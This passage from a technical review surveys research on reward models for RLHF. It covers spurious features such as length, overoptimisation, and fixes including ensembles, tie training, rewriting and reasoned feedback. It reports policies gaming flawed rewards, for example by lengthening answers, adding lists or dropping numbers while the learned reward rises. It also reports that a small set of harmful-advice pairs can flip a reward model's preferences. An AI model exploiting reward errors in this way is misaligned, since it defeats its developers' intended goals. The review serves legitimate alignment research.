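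To explain this, Puri and Prakash measured angles inside the reward model. The model represents an answer as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and gives a higher score the closer that direction is to a fixed "reward" direction. Sound answers were originally about 15 degrees closer to the reward direction than harmful ones. Politeness training reduced this gap to about 1 degree. Training on harmful advice removed most of the gap within the first 10 of 63 steps, while sound answers were still closer, and later made harmful answers closer by 1 to 1.4 degrees. Both kinds of narrow training therefore shrank the gap enough that it would be easy to reverse, although the researchers did not show that the reversal requires this narrowing.

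They tried 1,500 pairs in one case and saw the same reversal, but did not test smaller numbers systematically, so the minimum number needed is unknown. They also did not train a policy on the altered reward models.

### Whether a fragile reward model produces a bad policy

Of these studies, only *reWordBench* used its reward models to produce better answers, and even there the optimisation was fairly light. A reward model could fail many of the tests without doing much harm if the policy never produces the answers that it misjudges. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, develop this objection mathematically. They study policy gradient, the usual way of training a language model by reinforcement learning. In a simple version of their model, the rate at which training raises an answer's underlying weight is

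probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Some errors are therefore harmless. If a bad answer gets a reward that is too high but still below the policy's average, training generally still makes it rarer. If the policy almost never writes a particular answer, the first factor is close to zero and a wrong reward for it has little effect.

Other errors can help the policy learn. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 0.01, a mediocre one worth 0.6 with probability 0.4, and a worthless one the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.25. The excellent answer's weight rises at a rate of 0.01 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.0075, and the mediocre one's at 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.25) = 0.14, about 19 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the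 mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, and only the excellent answer gains weight.

Shang and colleagues guarantee that reward errors on rare answers make little difference only if those answers' starting probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with training time. In their units, with features of length 1 and reward errors of up to 2, to guarantee a policy within 1% of the one that the true reward would produce, the starting probability must be below about one in 2.2 million for one unit of training and about one in 49 billion for two. Above the threshold, the theorem no longer rules out harm, though harm may not follow. Best-of-N has no such protection, because it selects an overrated answer whenever one appears among the N.

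Studies differ on how well benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation in a synthetic setting, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared benchmark results with human preferences between the trained policies and found a correlation of 0.77, with accuracy among the best predictors.

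In the largest of these comparisons, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and the correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87. When they trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models, however, the benchmark helped to identify poor reward models, but suitably matched ones with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

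Neither result is much evidence about heavy optimisation. Choosing the best of 16 responses moves a policy by a KL divergence of only about 1.8, and Gao and colleagues found that quality typically starts to decline at larger divergences. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, Malik and colleagues reported each policy's best checkpoint from training, which would hide a later decline. The tasks mostly measured skills such as mathematics and coding, so they would also be unlikely to reveal a change in values.

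Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies when the reward model and the policy came from different versions of Llama, or when the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used to train the policy. A general benchmark cannot detect the second problem, which is one of coverage. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's answers differ from those the policy writes. They also found that the spread of a reward model's scores across a policy's answers matters, and accuracy does not measure that spread.

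The objection therefore weakens some test results more than others. A reward model that fails on encoded prompts may do no harm, because the policy does not write the prompts. Reliance on length or self-praise is more worrying, since a policy can easily produce long or self-praising answers. Shang and colleagues tried to build this distinction into benchmarks by giving more weight to the errors that would most harm a particular starting policy. Their measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

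## Trials of better-chosen or richer training comparisons

Adding comparisons about harm seems to have reversed one open reward model's preference for harmful text, so the right data can correct a wrong target. Random sampling finds such data slowly. In the chatbot example, only 2% of pairs separate correctness from length.

Researchers have tried to get more from each label by choosing which pairs people judge, building pairs that separate the intended feature from the spurious one, asking judges for reasons, and giving some existing pairs more weight. Some of these methods work only if someone already knows which feature is spurious.

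### Asking about the most informative cases

The method in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* starts from a fixed collection of recorded runs and selects which ones people should judge. Its reward model keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The algorithm picks the run whose place in a ranking would most reduce uncertainty about those weights. People then compare this run with a few they have already ranked until its place is clear.

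If the ranking already holds 64 runs, about six answers are enough to place another, because each answer halves the remaining range. The new run's position then implies a comparison with each of the other 64, so about six answers give 64 labels. But a wrong first answer puts the run in the wrong half of the ranking, which could make up to 32 of those labels wrong. The paper's simulated judges made few mistakes, and the paper lists sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

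The tests use six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends with calm water, so calm water predicts success, even though the water would calm wherever the agent stopped. In the other three, 90% of training levels share a misleading regularity, such as a goal in the same place.

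With the same number of comparisons, policies trained on the resulting rewards usually did better than policies from ordinary preference learning. The mean true return rose from 8.7 to 17.7 in a world with lava and from 3.5 to 7.2 in one where the goal moved, but hardly changed in a door-finding task. The gains came mostly because the reward model learned the wrong goal in fewer training runs. With only five runs per task, the statistical evidence is weak. A simpler method that chose single pairs by expected information, without building a ranking, did not reliably beat ordinary preference learning, so the ranking may matter more than the choice of questions.

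The method did not require anyone to name the spurious feature, but it can choose only among recorded runs. If no run showed calm water away from the goal, no question about those runs could distinguish calm water from the goal.

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for informative cases where a policy and its reward model disagree. The starting policy writes several answers to each prompt, eight in the main experiments. Each answer then gets a conflict score:

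conflict = | standardised reward − standardised log-probability |

To standardise a value, one subtracts the average for that prompt's answers and divides by their standard deviation. An answer has a conflict score of 2 if its reward is one standard deviation above average and its log-probability is one standard deviation below. The algorithm selects prompts where the average conflict is high and the policy and reward model rank the answers differently. A judge labels the answers to those prompts, the reward model trains on the labels, and the policy then trains on the revised reward.

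For their safety test, the researchers trained the starting policy on seven of 19 categories of harm and the reward model on eight, with one category in common. Neither model had trained on environmental damage, and the reward model gave a high score to a high-conflict answer that explained how to dump toxic chemicals unnoticed. A second test used helpfulness comparisons. In both tests, either a stronger reward model or GPT-4o stood in for the human judge. The researchers also used the stronger reward model to score the trained policies, so the results with GPT-4o as judge are the more independent check.

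| Extra labels | Judge | Safety score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random answers | Reward model | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Random answers | GPT-4o | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| High-conflict answers | Reward model | −2.90 | 3.36 |
| High-conflict answers | GPT-4o | −3.53 | 3.31 |

The high-conflict samples scored better than random samples of the same size, so selection clearly helped, but it does not explain all of the improvement. When the researchers raised the conflict threshold from 1.4 to 1.6, the method selected fewer answers, yet the safety score improved from 1.59 to −2.90. The score for random samples of matching size also improved, from 2.27 to −0.64, and it is unclear why fewer random labels should help.

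The experiments do not limit the number of labels, so they do not show how well the method works with few labels. The method also cannot find errors that the policy and the reward model share. If the policy often flatters users and the reward model rewards flattery, the two agree, and nobody checks those answers. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues accept this risk because they assume the starting policy is strong enough to trust where the two models agree.

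### Generating answers that the reward model gets wrong

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, do without new human labels. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to search for its own mistakes:

1. Take the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work found to have the most influence on what a reward model learns.
2. Rewrite each preferred answer with a policy trained on the same preferences. At each step, choose from the policy's most likely next words one that lowers the learned reward. For each rejected answer, use a policy trained on reversed labels and choose words that raise the reward.
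3. Keep the new versions that reverse the reward model's ranking of the pair. Add them to the data with the label that the original answer had, and retrain.

They tried this on 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF and 75,077 from the safety dataset BeaverTails. To test the retrained reward models, they padded answers with needless text and capitalised, repeated or misspelled harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less than they had before retraining. Accuracy on unaltered pairs held up, and policies produced by best-of-N, reinforcement learning and DPO still wrote readable, varied and useful answers.

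REFORM doesn't require knowing which features are spurious, but it relies on rewritten answers still deserving their original labels. Suppose 10 out of 100 rewritten "good" answers are actually bad, and the reward model rightly scores them low. If it also wrongly scores 18 of the 90 good ones low, the filter keeps 28 answers, more than a third of which have the wrong label. Pathmanathan and Huang used the language model Gemini to measure how often rewritten answers stayed good or bad as intended, and suggest that people could label the new pairs. Such a check seems worthwhile, given that 1,000 pairs favouring harmful advice were enough to reverse a strong reward model. Both datasets are fairly large, so the results provide little evidence about reward models trained on a few hundred comparisons.

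### Training on ties

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) use ties, which are pairs of equally good answers, to weaken the influence of spurious features. They add each tie to the training data as an ordinary comparison and pick the winner at random.

Suppose a chatbot's reward model adds 0.5 to an answer's score for each paragraph. Two answers are both correct, but one is two paragraphs longer, so it scores 1 point more. As with the spoon clips, this gap gives a loss of 0.31 if the longer answer is labelled better and 1.31 if the shorter one is. If the labels are random, the average loss is 0.81, compared with 0.69 for equal scores, so training shrinks the gap.

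For a score gap m and a difference in length d, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weight on length is

½ tanh(m / 2) × d

Here m is 1 and d is 2, so the slope is 0.46. A training step of size 0.1 lowers the weight on length from 0.5 to about 0.45. The weight on correctness stays the same because the two answers are equally correct. The weight on length changes more slowly as the gap shrinks and stops changing when it reaches zero. A negative weight would rise towards zero in the same way. The effect resembles that of the consistency penalty Wu and colleagues applied to paraphrases, but training on ties requires no change to the loss.

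### Why more of the same comparisons may not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues also explain why ordinary comparisons can leave weight on a spurious feature however many there are. They analyse DPO for a policy whose implied score is a weighted sum of features, and they assume that training changes the scores only slightly. Under this approximation, training ends with the weights

θ = (2 / β) Σ⁻¹ μ

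Here μ is the average difference in features between the preferred and rejected answers, and Σ is the average of Δφ Δφᵀ. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. A spurious feature can gain weight because preferred answers have more of it on average, or because it tends to differ in the same direction as quality.

The formula is equivalent to a least-squares fit whose target is the same lead for every preferred answer over the rejected one. Suppose judges always choose the better answer, which is better by 1 point in half the pairs and by 3 points in the other half. At both quality gaps, the better answer is a paragraph longer in 90% of pairs and a paragraph shorter in 10%. Scoring on quality alone would produce very unequal leads, and putting some weight on length makes them more equal. With β = 1, the weights are 0.59 per point of quality and 0.66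 per paragraph of length, so an answer that is 1 point better but a paragraph shorter scores slightly below the worse answer.

These weights depend on the proportions of different kinds of pairs, so more data in the same proportions would not change them. If ties that differ by one paragraph make up 30% of the data, the weights become 0.69 for quality and 0.35 for length, and the better answer scores higher.

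The two sources of spurious weight cancel when judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and the features represent quality correctly. In that case, more labels bring the weight on length towards zero, as in the earlier calculation with 10,000 chatbot pairs. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove only that spurious weight usually remains, and their formula becomes unreliable once training changes the scores a lot.

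Their experiments suggest the problem can persist beyond that approximation. They trained a neural network on features scrambled by a fixed random function, then tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. The researchers' summary, *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, reports that accuracy stayed at around 25% as the data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 examples.

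With small datasets, however, training on ties made little visible difference. Ties correct a bias that remains after random error averages out, but random error can be the larger problem when there are few comparisons. Tie training is therefore more useful when data is narrow than when it is scarce.

In one test, the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Details such as street number and building age did not affect quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in training. The researchers trained the model with DPO and then removed or reversed the correlation.

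| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so the amount of extra data alone cannot explain why the second set helped more. The policy only had to choose between two given options, which is much easier to test than free writing and gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors.

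### Finding pairs that are really tied

In principle, balanced labels reduce the weight on any feature that differs between tied answers, so nobody has to identify the spurious feature. Pairs aimed at a particular feature, such as a correct short answer paired with a wrong long one, reduce the weight faster, but someone has to know which feature to aim at. The researchers' language-model experiment does not yet test whether ties work without this knowledge, because they knew the irrelevant details and chose ties accordingly.

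Someone also has to establish that the tied answers are equally good. A reader of the researchers' summary asked whether ties could stop a model from learning what looks good to a fallible judge instead of what is good. The researchers replied that ties would help if people could find pairs that were equally good but did not look equally good. If careful inspection is the best judgement available, ties can reduce the weight a model gives to what impresses a hasty judge, but they cannot correct mistakes that careful judges also make.

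Developers may already have many pairs they could label as ties, since judges often declare ties in datasets such as MultiPref. But two options that a judge cannot separate may still differ in ways that matter. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, for example, the undecided pairs contained information that the planner needed, and labelling them as ties would have trained the reward model to ignore it.

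RRM, a method from 2025, avoids judging such close cases by mixing in answers to other prompts. Two answers to unrelated questions are about equally useless for the prompt, however they differ in length, tone or format. As Moya, Semendinger and colleagues describe it, RRM gives these neutral pairs an evenly split label and does not require anyone to identify the spurious features. A possible weakness is that a reward model could learn to ignore length among irrelevant answers but still favour it among relevant ones. A related method, Crome, builds its pairs from causal rubrics, lists of the qualities that ought to make an answer better.

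### Choosing among ties

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, point out that training on RRM's many extra pairs takes computation, and ask whether a few well-chosen ties would be enough. The slope formula suggests how to choose them. A tie has no effect if the reward model already gives both answers the same score (m = 0), and its effect grows with the gap between the scores.

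A hard push is not always a useful one. When there are several spurious features, a tie can reduce the weight on one but increase the overall reliance on them. The exact effect depends on the curvature of the training loss and on which features are spurious, and developers rarely know either. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that, if the differences between tied answers follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

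m × tanh(m / 2)

A tie with a gap of 2 is therefore expected to help about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. In practice, this means training once on the ordinary comparisons, scoring all the candidate ties, keeping those with the largest gaps, and training again from the start.

In a simple linear model, 100 ties chosen this way worked as well as about 300 random ones. The researchers then repeated the hotel test and added one with emojis, in which the preferred answer was always the safe one and usually had more emojis. With 500 selected ties, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 random ties. On these tasks, the selection rule did at least as well as an estimate that took curvature into account and needed more computation.

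The selection rule can be used without knowing the spurious feature, but the researchers had to know it to make the ties in these tests, because they made each one by copying a preferred answer and changing only its irrelevant details. With ties from ordinary data, the rule could fail in the same way as REFORM's filter. If one answer in a supposed tie is really better, a good reward model will score the two answers far apart, and the rule will select that pair. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave constructing reliable ties to future work.

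### Asking judges for reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* introduces ReCouPLe, a method that trains a robot's reward model using judges' reasons for their preferences, such as why a judge prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's feature space. The method then splits the representation of each of the two runs being compared into a part along that direction and a remainder. The reward model learns to predict the judge's choice from the first part, and training penalises any difference between the scores of the two remainders.

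Suppose the judge chooses the run with the large red box. Size adds 3 points to that run's score and 1 point to the other's, while colour adds 2 points and 0. An ordinary reward model could fit the choice using either difference. If the judge's reason is size, the model has to fit the choice using the size gap, and the colour gap of 2 incurs a squared penalty of 4, which pushes that gap towards zero during training.

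The paper tests this in simulated tasks where a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The table shows how often reward models ranked pairs correctly after the colours were swapped.

| Comparisons per task | Picking, choices only | Picking, with reasons | Placing, choices only | Placing, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
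| 200 | 57% | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| 500 | 63% | 82% | 76% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 91% | 77% | 92% |

In the picking task, 200 comparisons with reasons produced a better reward model than 2,000 without. This is good evidence that richer labels can make up for having fewer comparisons. Not every comparison needs a reason, since accuracy on the picking task was still 78% when only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons per task had one.

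The difference was larger when the reward models used camera images. After training on a single task without reasons, they ranked only 17% of colour-swapped pairs correctly in picking and 5% in a pulling task, so they had clearly learned to judge by colour. Training on four tasks, in which the larger cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue, raised these figures to 53% and 59%, and adding reasons raised them to 96% and 98%. Varied tasks therefore helped even without reasons, much as moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels did, but the models still misranked more than 40% of the colour-swapped pairs in each task.

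Training the reward model to predict a score for the stated reason, without splitting the representation, helped much less. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often in the colour-swapped tasks than those trained on ordinary rewards.

A judge who gives a reason has to know what they value but does not have to notice the spurious feature, which is an advantage over methods that need someone to list possible biases. However, a program generated all the choices and reasons in these experiments, and in the cube tasks the reason was always the same correct one. People may give reasons that are vague, incomplete or wrong. A judge who is swayed by length might say that an answer was "more thorough", which would direct the reward model towards the feature it should ignore. Writing a reason also takes longer than choosing, and the paper suggests asking for one only where it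 would be most informative.

### Giving existing comparisons different weights

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) retrain the reward model without collecting new labels. They first estimate how each existing comparison affects a known bias, then reweight the comparisons accordingly.

Their measure of bias comes from RM-Bench, a test with correct and incorrect answers written in three styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. In Easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model whose scores depended only on content would be about equally accurate on all three.

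To estimate the effect of each comparison, the researchers sample many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model. If copies that do better on a particular training pair tend to do worse on the Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight would probably increase the bias. They call this quantity a susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

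Cov is the covariance across the altered copies, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If a pair's susceptibility is positive, giving that pair more weight would raise the benchmark loss. The researchers then calculate the weights that should make the reward model better on Hard pairs and worse on Easy ones. In one version they set a target for each of the three difficulty levels, and in another they set separate targets for five kinds of prompt at each level.

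| Reward model, built from Gemma 2 9B | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

The original reward model did worse than chance on Hard pairs, which suggests that it often followed style instead of content. With three targets, reweighting cut the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Normal pairs barely changed, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. Reweighting would therefore lower accuracy for someone whose prompts mostly resemble the Easy pairs.

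With three targets, accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing. The method helped the researchers trace most of this drop to a small class of training pairs. They confirmed this experimentally by changing how they treated those pairs, and used the finding to design the version with 15 targets. The weights also worked without recalculation for smaller and larger Gemma models, and partly for a Llama model, so developers could calculate them once and reuse them.

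Reweighting saves the cost of labels, but it needs a benchmark that separates the spurious feature from the intended one, so someone must already have identified the bias. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the improvement, and accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell slightly. Their main results are benchmark accuracies, which do not show how a policy would behave after training on the new scores.

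Reweighting also cannot add information that the comparisons lack. In the chatbot example, a set of 150 pairs contains about three in which correctness and length favor different answers. Giving those three pairs much more weight would make the reward model depend heavily on three noisy choices. If the set contained no such pairs, there would be none to reweight.

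## Trials of changes to the reward model and to how hard it is optimised

When the comparisons don't separate correctness from length, the weight the reward model gives to each depends on how it learns, which developers can change without new labels. They can also leave the reward model alone and limit how hard the policy optimises its scores. In the chatbot example, a reward model that splits a total weight of 1 equally between correctness and length gives a correct answer of one paragraph a score of 1 and a wrong answer of three paragraphs a score of 1.5. Changing how the reward model learns can reverse this order, which corrects the policy's target. Limiting optimisation leaves the order as it is and can only make the policy less likely to write the long wrong answer.

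### Cautious scores from several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random initialisations. Where the comparisons don't settle how a response should be scored, the members may give it different scores, which is a sign that those scores may be unreliable. Suppose one member scores only correctness and another scores only length. Both give a short correct answer a score of 1, but the first gives a long wrong answer 0 and the second gives it 3.

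| Combined score | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the members | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lowest member | 1 | 0 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1 | 0.375 |

The plain average still favours the wrong answer, while both cautious scores favour the correct one.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three scores with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They used ensembles of five small reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. With best-of-N, they raised N to 12,500. The ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under either cautious score, but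 it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy. Training on more comparisons also improved results, and ensembles added a further improvement.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores alone only reduced overoptimisation. Adding a weak KL penalty, with a strength of 0.01, prevented it with almost no loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimisation, and the policy then improved much less.

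Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

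One trial compared ensembles whose five members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. The task was summarising Reddit posts, and a larger reward model judged best-of-N summaries against ordinary ones. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining.

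The members' scores may not be directly comparable, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt. If one member scored every answer 10 points higher than the others did, its score would never be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

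### Errors that every member shares

None of these ensembles eliminated the problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot policy for helpfulness, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. A policy trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied much more of the original post. One trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. The members of each ensemble agreed that these changes were improvements, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

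In the chatbot example, this can happen when correctness and length agree in every comparison. Five members whose weights start near zero then all learn to split the weight almost equally between the two features, whatever order they see the comparisons in. They all score the long wrong answer 1.5, so the lowest score is also 1.5 and the variance is zero. A shared pretrained base makes such agreement more likely, because it determines which features are prominent for every member. Separate pretraining helps, but the five copies of T5 still learned from the same kind of text and then from the same comparisons.

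Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that optimising a large enough ensemble of reward models gives the same result as optimising the true reward, provided the members' errors average out to zero. They also prove that any error the members share remains however many members there are. For example, if each member's error has a shared part and a private part, each with a standard deviation of 1, the total error has a standard deviation of 1.41 for a single model, 1.10 for the average of five and 1.005 for the average of 100.

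Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method would do better in this example because it does not rely on disagreement between trained models. However, developers cannot apply it directly to a neural network.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, tested a practical form of pessimism. Their policy maximises a mixture of two quantities:

w × (average reward from the most trusted reward model) + (1 − w) × (lowest average reward from any model in the set)

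They first tried this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where each prompt had one right response. A perfect judge compared the right response with only two of the seven wrong ones. An ordinary reward model had no data on the other five, and the policy that optimised it made mistakes. When the researchers added three reward models with different random starts and set w to 0.4, the policy learned every right response. The extra models presumably helped because they scored those five responses differently.

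In the experiments on real language models, the reward model had one shared base with several output layers. Each layer gave a score and an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the score from the most certain layer was used as the reward. In long training runs, policies trained this way were about 4% more accurate, averaged over 16 benchmarks, than policies from ordinary training. Sharing a base saves computation but makes the output layers more likely to make the same errors.

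Computation limits the use of ensembles because every member has to score every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model. Another 2024 method, WARM, averages the internal weights of several reward models to produce one. In the two-member example, the averaged model would have weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and score the long wrong answer 1.5. Weight averaging can smooth out random errors, but it discards the disagreement between members, which is needed to calculate a cautious score. Eisenstein and colleagues note that research on weight averaging has used only members with shared pretraining.

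An ensemble can correct a wrong target when some of its members have learned the right one, but if all of them share the same error, even the most conservative score gives the policy no incentive to avoid it.

### Restricting the information behind the score

Another approach is to stop the reward model from using irrelevant features. InfoRM, also from 2024, does this with an information bottleneck. The reward model compresses its internal representation of an answer into a short, noisy code and calculates the score from the code alone. Training penalises the amount of information in the code, so the model learns to keep only details that help predict the labels.

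The penalty should remove details unrelated to the labels. A spurious feature is harder to remove because it helps predict them. If correctness and length always agree, the code needs only one of the two, and the penalty favours correctness only if it takes less information to encode.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend the bottleneck in a method called CausalRM. It divides the representation into two codes, one for causal factors, which ought to affect the score, and one for everything else. Four pressures shape them during training:

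1. The score depends only on the causal code, which has to predict the human choices.
2. A penalty limits how much information each code contains.
3. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from the two codes together, so details that leave the causal code have to go into the other one.
4. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to guess the human choices from the non-causal code, and training changes that code to make the adversary fail.

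The adversary has no information about which features are causal either. If length predicts the labels, the adversary can use it, so the fourth pressure tends to move length out of the non-causal code and into the causal one. Only the limit on the causal code counteracts this. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the method separates the right features.

For one test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data they added it to 30% of both kinds, so it no longer indicated which answer was better. They also used each reward model to train mathematics policies. The table includes GoalRM, an earlier method that adds a second training objective to help separate good answers from bad.

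| Reward model | Accuracy on mathematics pairs | Policy's correct answers, familiar problem sets | Policy's correct answers, new problem sets | Accuracy lost to the added phrase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% | – |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% | 11.4 |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 1.7 |

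CausalRM did best on every measure. The scores it gave to mathematics solutions also barely changed with length, whereas the other reward models tended to favour shorter solutions. This is good evidence that the method can change what a reward model rewards.

However, the training data contained the information needed to reject the phrase. If the researchers added it independently to each answer, it appeared only on the preferred answer in 64% of pairs, only on the rejected answer in 4%, and on both or neither in the rest. The result shows that CausalRM makes better use of pairs that go against a shortcut, but not that it would work without such pairs.

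InfoRM's results show that a reward model can do well on a test for one known bias and still fail when a policy is trained against it. InfoRM resisted the phrase well and was nearly as accurate as the standard model on mathematics pairs, but its policy ended up far worse than it started. The learned reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Yang and colleagues ran InfoRM for comparison with their own method, and different settings might have suited it better. In dialogue, InfoRM's policy did not collapse, and CausalRM's policy beat it less often than it beat the standard model's policy.

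### Keeping scores near zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) restrict the reward model's scores in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes a reward model to keep widening the gap in score between two answers even after it ranks them correctly, and the model can do this by enlarging the internal numbers from which it calculates the score. According to Hong and colleagues, training makes the size of these numbers vary too much between answers, and this is the main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar data.

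One remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, penalizes the reward model when its scores for a batch of training examples do not add up to zero. This does not rule out extreme scores, since 100 and −100 also add up to zero, but the researchers who proposed it found that it made the model's internal numbers less variable.

They define four situations for testing a reward model, according to whether the prompts and the language models that wrote the responses are new:

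| Situation | Prompts | Models that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Same as in training | Same as in training |
| Prompt-disjoint | New | Same as in training |
| Response-disjoint | Same as in training | New |
| Mutual-disjoint | New | New |

An ordinary held-out test often covers only the first or second situation. Optimisation creates situations closer to the third and fourth, because the trained policy's outputs no longer resemble those of the models that supplied the comparisons.

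The penalty improved robustness in all four situations. It raised the accuracy of reward models with 8 billion parameters on difficult comparisons by more than 5%. Policies trained on the new scores also wrote answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers. This suggests that the policies exploited length less.

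It is less clear why the training penalty on the reward model helped. Halving every weight in the chatbot's reward model would make its scores less extreme, but the long wrong answer would still score higher than the short correct one. Smaller scores also weaken optimisation, since halving them has the same effect as doubling the strength of the KL penalty. But shrinking all the scores equally leaves every ranking unchanged, so scale alone cannot explain the gains on unfamiliar comparisons. The training penalty must also have changed which answers the reward model preferred, at least in some cases.

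### Adding ratings of separate qualities

The methods so far try to get more out of the comparisons alone, but developers can also use information from other sources. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network with two outputs. One predicts which of two answers people prefer, and the other predicts ratings of separate qualities, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus the squared error of the predicted ratings. The preference and rating datasets do not need to contain the same prompts or answers.

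A long wrong answer should have a low rating for correctness and a high one for verbosity. To predict both, the network has to represent correctness and verbosity separately, even if the more correct answer is also the longer one in every comparison. This makes correctness easier for the preference output to use, but that output may still rely on length.

The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for reward models built from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took the first three rows from an earlier study.

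| Training method | 40,000 comparisons | 400,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Comparisons plus practice at writing text | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Comparisons plus ratings of separate qualities | 71.0% | 72.8% |

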